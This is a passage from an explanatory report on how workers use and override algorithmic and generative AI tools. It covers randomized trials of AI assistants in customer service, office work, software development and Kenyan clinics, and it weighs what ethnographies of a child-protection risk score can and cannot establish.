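Admissions officers had information that the models lacked, including recommendation letters and reports from school counselors. They may have learned so much from the full application that the score added little. The study cannot show whether their decisions were better than the models', because a university that wants a varied class has no single correct list of applicants to admit.

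### What the other methods would have predicted

Overrides generally did harm in hiring and with mature car parts, but not with growth-stage parts or in the better half of Zalando's interventions. Someone who had read only the advice-taking experiments would expect harm almost everywhere, because participants in most of them know nothing useful that the algorithm doesn't, so they do better the more closely they follow it.

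The records look more like the results of the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which participants gave the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had useful private information. People who do this at work will make some valuable overrides and some harmful ones, and their average effect may be close to zero, as the effect on profit was in Zalando's second experiment.

Ethnographers would expect professionals to have reasons for overriding software. The Chinese loan officers' notes support this, since some of the reasons they gave were associated with higher profits. But sincere reasons can be wrong. The hiring managers had met their applicants and could probably have explained most of their exceptions. An ethnographer in the interview room might well have found those explanations convincing, because the evidence against them appeared only when researchers compared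 how long thousands of workers stayed in their jobs.

Averages for a whole profession can also hide people who are unusually good at overriding. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The sample is small, but the study suggests that those judges may have been better at picking out what mattered in the information the algorithm lacked. If a court limited every judge's overrides because overrides did harm on average, it would also stop these judges from making good ones.

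Hoffman and colleagues could identify managers whose exceptions turned out badly, but they couldn't tell whether those managers were prejudiced, overconfident or misled by charming applicants. A firm would need to know which before deciding whether to retrain a manager or limit the number of exceptions. The Chinese lender makes its officers write down their reasons for every decision. This gives it some of the detail an ethnographer would collect, for thousands of loans.

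## What do randomized trials of generative AI assistants at work show?

The Chinese lender could compare each officer's loan with the amount and interest rate that its AI recommended. A company whose staff use a generative AI assistant rarely has such a definite recommendation to compare with what the worker did. The assistant produces a draft, a summary or a conversation, and a worker may send the draft unchanged, rewrite it or take a single idea from it. Researchers can't calculate a weight of advice, because there is no single number for the worker to move toward.

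Randomized trials of generative AI assistants give a random subset of workers access to the assistant and compare their work with that of workers without it over weeks or months. Workers with access are free to ignore the assistant, whereas most advice experiments show the advice to every participant.

### What an offer is worth

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of offering people a tool, including people who never use it. Researchers can also estimate the effect on those who use the tool because of the offer, which economists call the local average treatment effect.

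Suppose a company offers an assistant to a random half of its staff. Of those with access, 40% use it, and it raises their output by 10%. The other 60% work as before. The average gain from the offer is:

(0.40 × 10%) + (0.60 × 0%) = 4%

Researchers who observe only the 4% average effect of offering the assistant can calculate the 10% effect on those who used it by dividing by 0.40, the share who took up the offer. A manager deciding whether to buy the assistant for similar staff needs the 4%. The 10% is more useful to a worker deciding whether to start using it, although the people who took up the offer may have had the most to gain.

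This division assumes that access affects work only through use. Suppose the assistant's suggestions also distract the people who ignore them and cut their output by 1%. The average gain is then (0.40 × 10%) − (0.60 × 1%), or 3.4%, and dividing by 0.40 gives 8.5% instead of the true 10%. Researchers also have to allow for workers who use the tool without being offered it. If 5% of the comparison group do, the offer raises use by only 35 percentage points, so researchers should divide by 0.35.

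### Faster chats and the same problems

The best-known workplace study of generative AI, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, was not a randomized trial. According to a summary by AI Native Landscape, it followed customer-support staff at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to one team after another. The paper first appeared in April 2023, so the assistant ran on an early GPT model. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) puts the average productivity gain at 14% to 15%, and 34% for novices. If managers gave the assistant first to teams that were about to improve anyway, some of this gain would be due to their choice of teams.

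Random assignment removes that doubt. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 5,940 customer-service agents at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, who had all been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in January and February 2024, about half had an assistant that used Alibaba's Qwen models. Early in each chat, the assistant suggested in a separate box what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The agent could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

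On an average working day, agents with access used the suggestions in 28.7% of their chats. Almost 18% of these agents never used them, while about 6% did so in every chat. The estimated effects were:

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of using the assistant in every chat instead of none |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer's rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
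| Share of customers dissatisfied | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Share of customers back with the same problem within three days | No change | No change |

The figures in the last column are about four times as large because access raised use by about a quarter. (The 32.3% is a logarithmic approximation, and the exact reduction is about 28%.) This column describes using the assistant in every chat, which few agents did.

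Ni and colleagues counted agents as using the assistant only if they sent or edited its text, so an agent who read the diagnosis, agreed with it and typed their own reply counted as a non-user. If such agents benefited, the effect of use in the table is too large. To check this, the researchers looked at agents who had access but never sent a suggestion, and found no significant effect of access on their work.

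Customers were a little happier, but just as many came back with the same problem. The assistant could help an agent understand a refund request sooner, but it could not change Alibaba's rules about who gets a refund.

The effect of access also varied widely around the average. It raised the ratings of the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings by 0.81 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean, as with Zara's franchise managers. That regression cancels out only if the analysis compares agents with others from the same fifth.

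Regression to the mean does not so easily explain why the top agents also replied more slowly when they used the assistant. Taobao's agents handle two or three chats at once. The top agents seem to have spent longer in their other chats before coming back to the first customer, and more of their customers returned within ten minutes. They used the assistant in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth, so they were not relying on it too much. The problem arose later in the chat, after the assistant's suggestions, so an experiment that measured only how far agents followed those suggestions would have missed it.

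### One tool in 66 firms

Taobao's agents all worked for the same company, but *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 66 large firms. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to a worker's email, documents and video meetings. Half of the 7,137 workers got access. The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024, when Copilot was new, and Microsoft asked each firm to keep the random assignment for six months. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

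Over 90% of workers with access tried Copilot at least once, but the average worker used it in 41% of weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75% of weeks. These firms had all volunteered to be early adopters, so the range among firms in general may be wider.

Dillon and colleagues examined how well different facts about workers predicted how often they used Copilot:

| What the researchers knew | Share of the variation in use that it explained |
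|---|---|
| Which firm the worker belonged to | 25.6% |
| The worker's earlier email, meeting and document habits | 11.8% |
| The firm's industry | 4.5% |

This supports the ethnographers' view that use depends heavily on the workplace. But firm, habits and colleagues' access together explained less than 30% of the variation, so people within the same firm also differed a great deal. The trial can't show what made firms differ, because it did not randomize training or management. That would require many firms to let researchers decide how they train and manage their staff. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) points out that even randomizing access to AI across firms is generally infeasible.

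Access to Copilot reduced the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. People who became regular users because they were given access saved an estimated 3.6 hours. They replied to about as many conversations as before, so they apparently did the same email work in less time.

The 3.6-hour estimate is probably too high, because the calculation treats anyone who used Copilot in fewer than half the weeks as a non-user. If the offer turned 36% of workers into regular users and another 50% into occasional users, who each saved half an hour a week, the occasional users would account for 0.25 of the 1.3 hours. The regular users would account for the other 1.05 hours, or about 2.9 hours each.

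### Work that involves other people

Workers used Copilot most often in video meetings, where it can summarize the discussion and answer questions about it, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can reorganize their own inbox without asking anyone, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical worker had only one close colleague with access to Copilot.

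An average effect can also be zero because opposite changes cancel out. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found that meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose at just as many.

Some shared work did change. When a document had several editors, it was ready about 42 hours sooner if its main editor had access to Copilot, compared with a usual time of 12 days. Documents that people wrote alone took as long as before. The effect of AI seems to depend less on whether work is solitary or joint than on whether workers can change their part of the job without anyone else's agreement. For example, catching up on a colleague's edits is part of joint work, but a worker can ask Copilot to summarize them without consulting anyone.

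Dillon and colleagues also tested whether Copilot's effects differed for workers with more colleagues who had it, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence about the effects of whole-team adoption, because even in the half of the sample whose colleagues had more access, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

An assistant that draws on a firm's own knowledge may change how people work together more directly. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) describes a randomized experiment on such an assistant with 316 employees in 42 teams. Employees with access became more central in their colleagues' collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks, and colleagues sought out specialists more often.

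Joint work also makes a trial that randomizes individuals harder to interpret. Suppose developers with an AI assistant write 10% more code, and colleagues in the comparison group write 5% less because they have to spend time reviewing it. The estimated gain is then 16% (110 compared with 95), although the two groups together produce only 2.5% more than before.

Software companies show signs of this burden. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains. These records have no randomized comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

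A company can also make its measure of output less informative by turning it into a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month. An engineer could raise that number by splitting one large change into three small ones.

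### Developers who would not work without AI

Some of the largest trials have involved software developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a trial of GitHub Copilot with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. Productivity rose by 26% on average, mostly among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. The effect also varied between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but by only 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

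METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result with sixteen experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Between February and June 2025, it randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had sped them up.

The two results are compatible if AI helps most when people don't already know what to do. METR's developers knew their projects well, so the AI had less to add. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) similarly finds that programmers gain much less from AI in more realistic settings than in experiments. Laboratory tasks tend to be short and well defined, and participants seldom have to fit their work into a large existing codebase.

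METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and has reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had been in the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results could be due to chance, since both intervals include no change.

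METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also discouraged people from taking part.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the trial, the trial will show no time saved. METR therefore thinks its second trial probably underestimated the benefit.

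This reasoning depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial, in which they misjudged AI's overall effect, gives some reason to doubt that they can. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data from the second trial. AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially, so their predictions seem to have contained some useful information.

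Habit could have biased the second trial in the other direction. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers are out of practice at working without AI, the trial has the problem that Wang and Baiocchi described in trials that randomize case by case, and its results overstate how much AI helps.

None of these trials is a good guide to how much coding tools help now. Early assistants mostly suggested the next few lines or answered questions, but newer agents can carry out long tasks on their own. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

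Evidence on these newer tools comes mostly from company records. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimates from this increase that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before.

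### Better notes in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that measured patient outcomes as well as how clinicians worked. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda Health clinics in Kenya to work with or without an AI tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

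The clinics had already learned that many clinicians would not ask for advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that clinicians used an earlier version of the assistant, which they had to consult deliberately, in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months. The version in the trial ran automatically, so its advice reached every clinician who had access, but this did not ensure that they followed it.

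A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 439 of these, the clinician did not fully follow sound advice and, in the panel's view, had no good reason not to. This minimum comes from subtracting all 195 cases of full compliance and all 82 in which the advice was neutral or poor.

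Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the AI tool. But the tool made no significant difference to the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which included missed diagnoses and return visits for unresolved symptoms. The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated rate was lower with the tool, and the range ran from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

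Clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so better notes may partly reflect what the AI wrote rather than what the clinician did. The tool did not detectably change whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic treatment. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the AI, so better advice could not have improved that outcome for most of them.

A clinician could still be right that the tool made a great difference to one patient. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician named Njeri, who credits it with helping to catch a child's illness: "That's something I would have missed on any other day." If the AI prevented five failures in every 1,000 visits, close to the researchers' best estimate, clinicians would have several such stories, and the trial could still have found no significant effect. Njeri's belief is about one visit, whereas METR's developers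 were mistaken about their average speed over many tasks.

### Why people stop

In the Copilot trial, weekly use among workers with access peaked at 55% and settled at around 37%, but the trial did not record why people stopped using the tool. Some may have tried it only during a training session. Others may have found its summaries unreliable or preferred ChatGPT, whose use the trial did not track. A firm that wanted to raise use would need to know the reason, because more training won't help someone who has found a better tool.

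Some researchers are starting to collect more of this information. The registered plan for *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a randomized trial among sales and support staff at a large technology company, includes measuring how many employees use the tools, how satisfied employees are, and whether they leave the company. But a satisfaction score doesn't show why someone is dissatisfied. METR discovered what was wrong with its second trial largely by talking to the developers, because its data on completed tasks didn't include the tasks they had held back.

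## What can a workplace ethnography establish, and what can it not?

Ethnographers learn a lot by talking to people and watching them work for months, and they often find practices that nobody had thought to measure. Their method is much weaker at showing how common a practice is or how much difference it makes.

### What one workplace can show

Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, argues that a well-conducted study of a single case can establish that a practice or process exists. For example, the Dutch police managers didn't notice that their staff had stopped passing on an algorithm's predictions. This one case is enough to refute the assumption that managers would always notice.

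Long observation also reveals the order of events. In the Dutch police, for example, the intelligence officers began to distrust the software after they had tried to use it.

Ethnographers can also find out what people mean when they say they use a tool. A manager may count every time someone opens it, while a worker may count only the times it changed a decision.

Whether a finding applies elsewhere depends on how the researcher states it. "Radiologists ignore AI" is a poor hypothesis to take from one hospital, because observing that hospital gives no reason to believe the same of others. Small recommends hypotheses of the form "when X occurs, whether Y follows depends on W". For instance, when an AI contradicts a radiologist, whether the radiologist reconsiders may depend on having the time and evidence to check. This still needs testing, but researchers at another hospital can use it to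 decide what to look for.

A well-chosen comparison can rule out an explanation, as the comparison of Urbanside's departments ruled out attitudes to AI. Christin found decoupling in both newsrooms and courts, so it doesn't require anything peculiar to journalism or law. But when a few workplaces differ in several ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

### What it cannot measure

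Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of radiology departments ignore their AI, to within five percentage points. Small gives the standard formula for a random sample from a large population:

departments needed = (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 385

Here 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, 0.5 is the most cautious guess at the share, and 0.05 is the margin of error. Spending another year in the same department, or choosing a department that seems typical, would not reduce the number needed. Small compares this to asking one American of average age, education and earnings about Turkey joining the European Union. Even after 200 more hours of interviews, nobody would take that person's answer as the country's opinion.

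Ethnographers also cannot say how large a tool's effect is, because they don't see the same workplace without it. If they watch someone change a decision after seeing a score, they have good evidence that the score mattered in that case. But a tool can affect decisions before anyone sees its output, as when the Colombian loan committees became more decisive because they expected a score.

### A child-protection hotline

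Researchers have used both records and observation to study a risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on county records such as earlier reports and criminal history. If the score for the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is 18 or more, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

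For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because a fault made the software read certain records as zero. A family with a long history could therefore appear to have little or none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with those the software should have shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

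Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all reports the software flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The tool also seemed to affect which families they investigated. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for reports that deserved the mandatory flag rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it.

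Taken alone, these records suggest that workers used the score and could tell when it was wrong, but they are also consistent with workers ignoring it. A worker who judged each family only from the call and the county's files would also have investigated more of the families with high correct scores. Workers investigated reports that deserved the mandatory flag about equally often whatever score they saw, which suggests they ignored the score in those cases. That makes it harder to attribute the rise from 58% to 71% to the displayed scores.

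De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers avoided many mistakes because they could still see the original records and had experience deciding without a score, but they could not test this explanation with the log of decisions.

### Watching the call screeners

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They did this in two visits within two weeks, which is very short for an ethnography.

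Workers checked the score against facts the software lacked. In one case, a father's records seemed to have raised the score, but the call screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Workers also discounted high scores that seemed to come from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

These observations show workers using other information to question a score, which supports part of De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation. But the county had fixed the fault by then, so the researchers never saw a worker catch one of the errors it caused. Only four of the nine call screeners said they had ever done the job without the tool.

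During the fieldwork, some workers also said they occasionally followed the score against their own judgment. Workers knew that an analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and one explained, "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool." Someone who had only the decision log could have mistaken this caution for trust in the software.

A workplace ethnography can catch errors that interviews alone would miss. One call screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. A researcher then watched the same person switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score, although the score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory.

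But the researchers saw call screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, and supervisors make 14 decisions. If this was the only change of mind among the seven recommendations, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%, even if the seven were a random sample. On their own, the observations show that the score can change a recommendation, but not how often it does.

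### Who reduced the racial gap?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, combined interviews from the same fieldwork with records from 2015 to 2018. They compared workers' decisions with an imaginary policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

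| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Gap in the original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 9.0 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20.0 points |

Workers may have corrected a biased algorithm, as the last two rows suggest, or they may have carried on much as before, since the gap was nearly as small before the tool arrived. The size of the correction also depends on the imaginary policy. If the county had investigated only the reports that should have received the mandatory flag, the gap would have been 11.7 points instead of 17.9.

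Both analyses also used corrected scores, which sometimes differed from the scores workers saw before 2018. If a supervisor followed a score that the fault had made too low, the analyses could count that decision as disagreement with the software.

Workers' accounts fit the idea that they narrowed the racial gap. Six call screeners and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services or the criminal justice system, which is more common among Black families. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, quotes a worker who said a decade-old prison term "has nothing to do with what's going on today". But the researchers interviewed them in July 2021, after the county had replaced the version of the tool that produced the records. The researchers also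 showed workers figures on the gap before asking for their thoughts, so some may have been explaining a result they had just learned about.

The new data changed two other results. In the original analysis, the score alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the new one it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). An apparent rise of about ten percentage points in the investigation rate after the tool's introduction disappeared. The original data had sometimes given several children the same identification number, and county staff recommended a different way of excluding families who already had an open case. Researchers who analyze records therefore also depend on people who know how the workplace produces them.

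The county gave the tool to everyone at once, and other policies changed around the same time, so neither records nor interviews can show what the gap would have been without the tool. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment at another child-protection agency, where access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. This suggests that a score can help workers reduce a gap, although the result may differ among workers with other beliefs and training.

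### Objections to fieldwork

Allegheny County publishes a great deal about its tool and lets researchers into its offices, which Kawakami and colleagues say is uncommon among public agencies. Such an agency may also take unusual care over its software. Dong and colleagues raised this problem with access about case studies in general. Small replies that no single site could represent all the others, so researchers should choose one for what they can learn from it, and unusual sites are often the most useful.

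This reply works better for some findings than for others. Most of the county's workers knew little about how the tool calculated scores, partly because its designers feared they would manipulate the inputs. If workers can know so little in such an open agency, the same can probably happen in a secretive one. But workers' resistance to faulty scores in Allegheny does not guarantee that staff elsewhere would resist them.

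People may also behave differently when someone is watching. Kawakami and colleagues asked workers to think aloud, which could make them consider a score more carefully. Researchers can reduce this problem by staying for months. Small also describes how the sociologist Michael Burawoy treats the researcher's intrusion as a starting point for the research. For example, if workers take trouble to justify an override to a visitor, they may be used to having to justify overrides.

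Ethnographers can also use the software to check what they see and hear. They could compare the override rate on days they visited with the rate on other days. They could ask workers to predict a score before running the tool, then discuss any surprises. Allegheny's call screeners already made such predictions as a game.

Another objection is that researchers choose which episodes to report, and a worker who contradicts an earlier statement makes a better story than 20 routine decisions. Kawakami and colleagues had two or three people analyze the data from each participant. This reduces the reliance on one person's reading of the notes, but it doesn't help with events that nobody wrote down.

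Small recommends choosing each new case to test the explanation suggested by earlier ones. After seeing a call screener give in to a high score, a researcher could look for the same behavior in a similar case, then in an office where nobody reviews overrides. If fear of review is the reason, workers there should give in less often. The researcher stops when new cases add almost nothing. This method makes it harder to build an explanation on one striking episode, but it doesn't show how often such episodes happen.

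Tools can change between fieldwork and publication. Lebovitz and colleagues began observing in 2019 and published in 2022. An explanation can remain useful after the tool is gone if it includes the conditions that matter, because a manager can check whether a new tool meets them. Workers' beliefs about a tool can also be slow to change. In 2021, some Allegheny workers still thought the score ignored the allegations in a report, although the county had added broad categories of allegation to the model in 2018.

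But a new version of the software can also remove the reason for a behavior, for example by explaining the bone-age estimates that Urbanside's radiologists could not check. Comparing two versions in the same workplace would help separate reactions to the software from habits that staff would bring to any tool.

### What to record for prediction

An ethnographer who wants to help predict how people will use a tool should record what those people intend to do before they see its output. Allegheny County's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that call screeners generate the score once they have entered complete information about a report. An observer could ask screeners for their recommendation just before they generate the score. Asking might make screeners reluctant to change their minds, so it would be better to ask in only a random half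 of cases and compare the final decisions in the two halves.

The notes should also include how many recommendations the observer saw, how many initially conflicted with the score, and how many of those the call screener then changed to match it. Another agency can then calculate how often the score changed a recommendation and see how few cases that figure is based on.

For each observation, the ethnographer needs to record the date, the tool's version, any known faults, and exactly what appeared on the screen. Without these details, a later researcher could match a worker's explanation to a score the worker never saw.

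The ethnographer should also record the incentives, including who reviews overrides, how often, and how much extra work an override takes. In Allegheny, supervisors who overrode a mandatory investigation had to write down their reasons, and some found this tedious. Workers might override the tool more often if the county dropped that requirement and the monthly discussions of overrides, even if the software and their opinion of it stayed the same.
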